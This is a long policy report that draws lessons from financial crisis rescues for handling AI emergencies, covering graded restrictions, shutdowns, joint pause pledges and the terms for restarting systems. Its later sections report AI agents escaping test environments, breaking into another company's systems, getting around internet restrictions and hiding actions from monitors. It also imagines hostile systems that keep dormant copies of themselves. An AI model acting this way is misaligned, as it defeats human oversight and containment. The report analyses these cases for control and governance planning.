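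Officials who act early must also decide how much to spend while their information is poor. Liang and colleagues recall that in April 2008 the IMF expected the financial sector to lose $945 billion. A year later its estimate was $2.7 trillion. A rescue fund based on the first estimate would have covered about a third of the losses in the second. Officials therefore need the power to increase their commitment as their estimates change, or they must start with a commitment that looks too large.

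### March 2020: when promises worked and when buying was necessary

When the Covid-19 pandemic reached Europe and the United States, governments supported their financial systems more often than in any earlier crisis, and no wave of bank failures followed. Laeven and Valencia credit the absence of failures to both the capital banks had built up since 2008 and the speed of the response. A count of crises cannot separate the effects of the two. The Federal Reserve's actions in two American bond markets allow a closer comparison of promises with purchases.

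Treasuries usually rise in price when investors are afraid, but in March 2020 mutual funds, hedge funds and foreign governments sold them to raise cash, and the dealers who normally buy them could not take so many. On Sunday 15 March the Federal Reserve said it would buy at least $700 billion of bonds over the coming months, $500 billion of them Treasuries and the rest mortgage securities. On 23 March it promised to buy whatever amount was needed.

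Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2021), in *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020 and the Response of the Federal Reserve*, argues that purchases did more than announcements to reverse the rise in Treasury yields. The ten-year yield rose by 64 basis points between 9 and 18 March, continuing to rise after the first announcement. It began to fall on 19 March, when the Federal Reserve sharply increased its daily purchases, four days before it made them unlimited. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of Treasuries in the first quarter. Yields on mortgage securities also fell when it bought more of them, which fits her explanation.

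Corporate bond prices recovered before the Federal Reserve had bought any of the bonds. On 23 March it announced that it would buy them for the first time, and on 9 April it raised the capacity of its two corporate bond facilities to $750 billion. It made its first purchases in May and eventually held about $14 billion, less than 2 per cent of that capacity.

Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2025), in *Whatever It Takes? The Impact of Conditional Policy Promises*, explain how such a small programme could have a large effect. Options are contracts that pay out if an asset's price rises above or falls below a set level, so they use changes in option prices around an announcement to estimate how much support investors expect in bad conditions and in normal ones. After the Federal Reserve's March announcement, investors expected the Fed to support corporate bond prices about five times as much if conditions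 worsened as in the middle scenario.

Suppose a bond has a four-in-five chance of being worth $95 next month and a one-in-five chance of being worth $60. A buyer who cares only about the average will pay $88. If the central bank convincingly promises to keep the price from falling below $85, the average rises to $93. The price can therefore rise by $5 today, and the central bank does not have to buy anything unless the bad outcome happens.

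The same promise does less for an investor who needs cash at once. A mutual fund that must pay departing customers tomorrow has to sell today, even if it expects prices to rise by next month. The promise helps the fund only if it persuades somebody else to buy immediately, and in March 2020 the dealers had little room for more Treasuries. The first announcement also set an amount to buy over several months, but the sellers needed a buyer that week.

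Both studies can therefore be right. Fear of what might happen later was depressing corporate bond prices, and the promise reduced that fear. Many sellers of Treasuries needed cash immediately, so the Federal Reserve had to buy. The euro area's 2012 bond-buying programme, which was never used, worked like the corporate bond facilities, by reducing fear about the future.

Neither study rules out every other influence. The corporate bond announcement came on the same day as the promise of unlimited Treasury purchases, when Congress was close to agreeing on a relief package of about $2 trillion. When Treasury yields turned, the Federal Reserve was also lending dollars to more foreign central banks and supporting money market funds. Vissing-Jorgensen considers other explanations and finds them less convincing, but a few days of prices are not enough to completely separate the effects of all these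 measures.

A promise can also have drawbacks even when the central bank buys little. Haddad and his co-authors find that after the announcement, investors continued to expect extra support in bad times. That expectation can keep markets calm in the next shock, but it can also encourage companies to borrow more and investors to take risks they expect the central bank to share.

### How much extra risk do rescues cause?

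In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014), Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura tested whether American banks took more risk after receiving TARP capital. They used banks' applications for the money to compare banks that the government approved with other applicants. But officials might have chosen banks that were about to behave differently anyway. To account for this, they also used banks' political connections, based on the banks' locations, which affected their chance of approval but had no obvious effect on how risky their later loans would be.

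The approved banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities than the others. They took this extra risk mostly within the broad categories that regulators used to measure risk. A bank could, for instance, replace a safer business loan with a riskier one and still need the same amount of capital. The government's money improved the banks' official capital ratios, but their share prices became more volatile and their estimated risk of default rose.

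This is good evidence that aid changed how banks behaved, but some of the change may not have been moral hazard. The government wanted banks to keep lending in a recession, and some of the riskier loans may have gone to people who otherwise couldn't have borrowed. The study also measures what banks did after a rescue, while the main objection to overwhelming force is about what banks and their lenders do beforehand because they expect to be rescued.

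Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter (2012) came closer to measuring that expectation in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*. They studied German banks from 1995 to 2006 and used regional politics to explain why some were more likely to be rescued. When a bank's expected chance of rescue rose by two standard deviations, a large change, its probability of getting into serious trouble rose from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent, an increase of more than 40 per cent.

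Both studies support keeping strict rules on banks that can expect help, and the American one suggests that official capital ratios alone may not reveal the extra risk. Neither shows that a government should refuse to stop a general panic. The German banks were mostly small, and their rescues took place in fairly calm times. A promise to support a whole market could encourage much more risk because every lender can rely on it, or it could encourage less if such promises are so rare that nobody plans around them.

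## What carries over to an AI emergency

Financial rescues work on people and institutions, which act differently when their expectations change. An emergency caused by AI systems would also involve software that acts by itself. Companies now use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by running code, searching the web and operating other software. If agents began to do serious damage, developers and officials could take graded measures, such as limiting what the agents can access, who can use them or which new models developers may train. Or they could halt every system or activity of a given kind at once.

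### Who has made the comparison

Chatham House, a British think tank, uses the response to the 2008 crisis as one of three models for an AI crisis, alongside the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic. It attributes the 2008 response to four conditions: the harm hit all the major economies, capable institutions already existed, officials understood the cause, and a few of them had the authority to act quickly. Its main lesson is to build institutions and draft agreements before an AI crisis, because governments rarely create them during one.

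The advice to prepare is sound, but the account of 2008 is oversimplified. For thirteen months American officials had no power to put capital into banks, and neither they nor lenders knew which firms held the losses. Officials could easily face a similar lack of information in an AI crisis because, as Chatham House itself points out, private companies hold most of the information about what their systems can do.

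Two other works borrow from finance. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, start from how banks manage the risk of faulty models. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) borrows stock exchanges' automatic trading halts.

Geithner argues in detail that officials should meet financial panics with overwhelming force, but none of these works makes a similarly detailed case for AI emergencies. Any parallel below without a named author is this report's inference from the financial cases.

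### What an announcement can and cannot do

A guarantee stops a bank run if depositors believe it, because they no longer have a reason to withdraw their money. But a promise will not stop an AI agent that is copying itself from one computer to another. Someone has to cut off its network connection, computing power or access to tools. Officials therefore cannot expect to make a large commitment without having to carry it out, as they sometimes can in a financial panic.

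People would still react to announcements in an AI emergency. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. According to Chatham House, some British hospital organisations shut down their systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. Clear instructions might have kept some of those systems running. An AI emergency could also set off an ordinary bank run, in which case guarantees and loans would work as they do in any other panic.

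Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI system's beliefs might matter too. A system weighing its chances of escaping human control would face more uncertainty if people had credible ways to contain it. He offers no evidence that this would deter a real system. Publicity could also help a hostile system, and he imagines one that hides dormant copies of itself and revives them when the news shows that officials are lifting restrictions. Officials in a financial panic want everyone to know what they will do, but against a hostile system they would have reason to publicise their ability to stop it and keep the details secret.

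### Closing first and reopening later

Most forceful responses to financial crises keep institutions running, but halting AI systems would take services away. The national bank holiday of 1933, which temporarily closed banks, is therefore a closer model than the rescues of 2008.

The holiday suggests that a halt should cover every system likely to share the fault. When Michigan closed its banks alone, people there drew cash from neighbouring states. If one developer stopped its agents alone, customers could move their work to a competitor whose agents had the same weakness. Nagaraj and Lee show that when many firms build agents on one underlying model, a fault in that model reaches all the firms at once, and adding more agents of the same kind does not dilute the risk. A halt may therefore need to cover every agent that runs on a particular model, whichever company operates it.

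A closure also achieves little unless officials use the time, as they did in 1933 when they sorted the banks before reopening them. An AI halt would require similar work, from finding the fault to restarting systems in stages. Indonesia's closure of only some of its banks in 1997 is a warning against halting a few conspicuous faulty AI systems while leaving others with known faults in use.

The parallel is weakest when banks reopen and AI systems restart. In 1933 the government could still repair the insolvent banks that officials had reopened by mistake. An AI developer that restarts a dangerous system by mistake may be unable to repair the damage.

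### Losses that no reserve can cover

Nagaraj and Lee explain why AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. Capital works because a dollar of it offsets a dollar of loss from any source, and because money lost today can be replaced tomorrow. Agents cause different kinds of harm, such as leaking a customer record or sending a payment to the wrong person, and these have no common unit of measurement. The safeguards are not interchangeable either, since having spare staff to review an agent's actions does not give a company a way to undo them. Some harm, such as the theft of private data, cannot be undone.

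They also show how risk builds up when agents work for longer without review. If each step has a probability h of a harmful action, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

An agent with a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm at each step has about a 1 per cent chance of causing harm in 100 steps and a 63 per cent chance in 10,000. Monitoring helps if someone can stop a harmful action beforehand or reverse it afterwards. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when actions are irreversible and reviewers cannot intercept them, no amount of detection can satisfy a strict limit on risk, so only prevention works.

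The proof adds little to its assumption, because later controls obviously cannot help with an action that nobody can intercept or reverse. The assumption fits some real actions, such as irrevocable payments. But the paper is preliminary and uses illustrative numbers, so it does not show how much of the danger comes from such actions.

Officials can prevent irreversible harm by halting AI agents or by taking a narrower measure, such as removing the agents' ability to make irrevocable payments or delete backups. The risk of such harm is therefore a good reason to act early, but it justifies stopping everything only when officials cannot tell which actions are dangerous or cannot block them separately.

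### The price of stopping

Suppose an AI emergency would do 100 units of harm to society, and a halt that reliably prevents it would do 1 unit. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of the emergency is above 1 per cent. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI systems, so that a halt would do 20 units of harm, the chance must exceed 20 per cent. Greater dependence might also make the emergency itself more damaging, which would lower the threshold. Officials would still have to accept a much larger certain harm based on uncertain evidence.

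Gruetzemacher proposes reducing the harm from a shutdown in advance by making food and medicine supplies and electricity networks better able to withstand one. He argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic measure if they expect its side effects to be manageable. This preparation would be useful even if officials later chose smaller steps, because it would make the drastic measure a realistic option.

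The bank holiday stopped a system already close to a standstill, but halting AI systems before they had done visible damage would interrupt services that people were using successfully. The government might never be able to prove the emergency was real.

### Proposals for tiered responses

Gruetzemacher considers cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. He separates accidents, such as agents reacting to one another too quickly for people to oversee, from adversarial cases, in which a system resists efforts to stop it. He sets out three classes of response for each.

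| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: local measures | Automatic off switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency control of computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
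| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher mostly recommends circuit breakers, automatic mechanisms that people can reset quickly. American stock exchanges use them to stop trading when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors have a similar emergency shutdown. If the mechanism breaks, it should disconnect the system.

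Adversarial cases need deliberate escalation, with higher-ranking officials authorising each step. Restrictions stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because a contained system may start again when they end.

This scheme matches the response to the danger, but officials may not know which column applies. Telling a malfunction from deliberate resistance could be as hard as telling an illiquid bank from an insolvent one, and Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification. He also expects a large jump between restricting one data centre and restricting many, because a problem that has spread beyond one centre has probably spread widely. A step-by-step response may therefore lack an intermediate measure where officials most need one.

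Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classify events by their severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their mildest category, deviation, covers events that people can contain fairly easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction. The difficulty of interrupting the harm is probably the better guide to choosing a response, since officials can risk a failed first step only if they will get another chance.

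Stix and colleagues recommend limiting in advance where companies use AI agents, which tools the agents have and how they may use them. They also want emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect. They warn that a vague definition of loss of control could lead people to raise false alarms over lesser events.

Developers also have their own tiers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, the framework requires safeguards even during development. These tiers can restrict a model before it does harm, but they depend on the company measuring its own model accurately and in time.

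### The case for steps and the case for a halt

Graded measures keep useful services running while investigators look for the fault, and the response may depend on some of those services. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Halting every capable model would also shut down the ones used for defense. Investigators may also learn more by watching a restricted system than by studying a stopped one.

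Smaller steps make false alarms easier to tolerate. Suppose nine alarms in ten are false. If every alarm shuts down all the systems, the public will endure nine expensive shutdowns for each real emergency, and officials may ignore the real alarm when it comes. Officials are more likely to keep responding if most alarms lead only to closer monitoring or a short pause.

A halt does more to protect against rapid spread. If WannaCry had grown at a steady rate from one computer to 200,000 in a day, it would have doubled about every 80 minutes. Officials who took an ineffective step and waited four hours to judge it would have faced a problem nearly eight times as large. Gruetzemacher describes a similar danger with a capable AI system that has just escaped. For a short time it still depends on computers that people can identify, but later it may have copies elsewhere. A failed partial measure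 could use up the time when the system was easy to stop.

Fast spread does not always require a broad response, though. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry by registering a single internet domain name, which worked because it acted on the mechanism that kept the attack going. Fast spread strengthens the case for a halt mainly when nobody has found such a mechanism.

Officials may also recognise the danger late. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, considers the possibility that very general abilities will emerge from groups of specialised agents. One agent might search for company reports, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing work that none could do alone. Testing each agent separately would miss the group's abilities, and there might be no clear moment when the group became dangerous.

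Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking what groups of agents can do and how quickly their abilities grow. Their scenario is a hypothesis about future systems. It strengthens the case for a halt, because small steps might be too weak by the time officials recognised the problem. It also complicates that case, because officials might not know which agents to stop.

### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

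OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had to choose between partial and broader pauses in 2026. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI models gained internet access during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI immediately paused research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI uses that label for a model that can plan and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets given only a general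 goal. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI was also still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

Anthropic also took partial measures. The Beijing news site 千龙网 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment. The company froze the configuration of some training environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

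| Date in 2026 | Event at OpenAI | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models break into Hugging Face | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Astra may have critical cyber capability | Internal activities below the new security standard |
| 18 August | Company reports a slower pace of development | Reinforcement learning on models for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run remains on hold |
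| 20 September | An agent in training gets around internet restrictions | The affected training run |
| 25 September | Company announces a wider pause | All other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models |
| 1 October | Training resumes | |

The July and August measures did not prevent the incident of 20 September, in which the agent sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to 千龙网. But Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

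In August OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. Stopping this run took two and a half hours, five times that limit if the rule applied here. At WannaCry's average speed, a problem would have grown more than threefold in that time.

The September pause came close to a decisive halt for one class of activity inside one company. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers kept running. OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved, although its reward system had already correctly penalised the behaviour.

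The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The 11-day count starts on 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced the wider pause.

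This sequence shows that a developer can stop important work for days while keeping its public services running, and use the time to find serious faults. Some of those faults had apparently remained after the security work in August. This supports searching more broadly at the first serious incident, even if the company limits what it stops.

The OpenAI case is much weaker evidence about whether graded measures would end a real emergency. The September agent asked a chatbot questions, and OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones. No system was spreading across other companies' computers while staff decided what to do. We also don't know whether a full halt in July would have prevented the September incident or only delayed it.

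OpenAI decided what its pauses covered and when to end them. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked in Exame whether the company would patch the problem and restart quickly or find the underlying cause. OpenAI restarted after 11 days, but that does not show whether it had found the cause.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. During a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

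### A joint halt as a backstop

If one company pauses alone, its competitors keep developing AI. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes this situation, and fear of it is behind many decisions not to pause. Expectations matter much as they do in a bank run, because a developer or a state may be willing to stop only if it expects others to stop too.

Suppose two similar developers are each deciding whether to pause. The table shows the value of each outcome to the first developer, in invented units. The second developer faces the same choice.

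| First developer's choice | Second developer pauses | Second developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 8 | 0 |
| Continue | 7 | 5 |

Both do best if they pause together, but each would rather continue if the other continues. As in Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank, there are two equilibria. If the first developer thinks the second will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 8p and continuing is worth 7p + 5(1 − p). It should pause if

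8p ≥ 5 + 2p, or p ≥ 5/6.

A doubt of more than one in six is therefore enough to keep both developers running, even though both would prefer a joint pause.

A conditional pledge can remove that doubt. Each developer promises to stop if an independent body confirms that the other has agreed to stop at the same time. A developer that signs gets 8 if the other signs and 5 if the other doesn't, so it no longer risks getting 0. Deposit insurance similarly protects depositors who keep their money in a bank when others withdraw theirs.

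The pledge is not enough if continuing alone is worth 9 instead of 7. Each developer then prefers to continue whatever it expects the other to do, while wanting the other to stop. An agreement would need inspections and a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. Which case is closer to reality depends on how dangerous developers think the technology is and how much they expect to gain from being ahead.

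A joint halt also costs more than a successful bank guarantee. Nobody has to pay out on a guarantee that depositors believe, but developers have to stop if the trigger for a joint pledge occurs, even when they all believe the pledge. The pledge can still make a halt unnecessary by helping to prevent the emergency. Developers who know that a defined incident will halt everyone have a reason to prevent it, and less reason to neglect safety for a lead they might be unable to use.

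The promise could also create bad incentives. A developer that had fallen behind might welcome a halt that stopped its rivals, and others might rush risky work before a halt was triggered. Careful developers would bear the losses from a careless one's failure, which is a form of moral hazard. The agreement could reduce this problem by making the developer that caused the incident restart last or compensate the others for their losses. But that would give the developer a stronger reason to hide the incident, so the agreement would need outside monitoring.

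Chatham House recommends that companies prepare synchronised responses to agreed "red lines", including model shutdowns, which comes close to proposing a joint halt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down together, and Exame reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. This support resembles the "second line of defence" in Korea's 1997 rescue, in which governments were prepared to consider lending.

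The measure that worked in Korea was a closely monitored agreement among a limited number of banks to renew their loans. Leading AI developers are also few enough to negotiate with one another. But checking that none of them is secretly training a model would be harder than counting renewed loans, particularly across countries that do not trust each other.

### Authority, rehearsal and the terms for restarting

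Doubts about legal authority helped delay the national bank holiday in 1933. To avoid such delays, Chatham House wants governments to create emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could demand data from companies, impose temporary restrictions and open channels to other governments. Courts would set limits, and strict transparency rules would guard against abuse. Kathryn Judge's proposed power to guarantee debts in a financial panic would likewise be granted beforehand, with a time limit on its use.

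Automatic triggers suit small measures better than large ones. A circuit breaker that wrongly stops one training run loses the developer some time, but people may die if it wrongly shuts down a country's networks. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves the widest shutdowns for the highest political authority and extremely strong evidence, although he concedes that such evidence may not arrive quickly. He would consider automatic action at that scale only in extreme cases, for example when people can no longer carry out containment themselves.

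A trigger also has to be something people can observe. An agent reaching the internet from an environment meant to be isolated is a clear event, whereas people may argue about whether "loss of control" has occurred while the problem spreads. Triggers based on clear events will miss the gradual growth in group abilities that Tomašev and colleagues describe, so officials would also need to set limits on trends.

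Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance and practising decisions in scenario exercises. It cites an international agreement to reduce certain refrigerant gases, which diplomats had drafted years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. Awalt's draft banking laws served the same purpose in 1933. The OpenAI training run that failed to stop suggests that exercises should include real shutdowns. Developers need to know that the shutdown command works and that staff will recognise when to give it.

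The terms for restarting after a halt are harder to copy from finance. In 2022, the Bank of England could announce an end date for its bond purchases because pension funds had the means to fix their own problem by that date. Nobody can promise to find a fault in an AI system by a certain date, and a hostile system might only have to wait for the halt to end. But a halt with no end date would become more expensive every day, giving companies a growing reason to evade it. It would be safer to set a date for reviewing the halt than for ending it.

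Gruetzemacher suggests that systems should first return in a restricted "safe mode" while people check that the threat is gone. Someone other than the developer should probably approve the restart. In 1933, a Reserve Bank that approved a member bank's reopening had to support that bank afterwards, so it had a reason to be careful. An AI company that approves its own restart gains from a quick decision and bears only part of the harm if the decision is wrong. Outside evaluators could check the repairs, but they would need access before training resumed and the authority to delay it.
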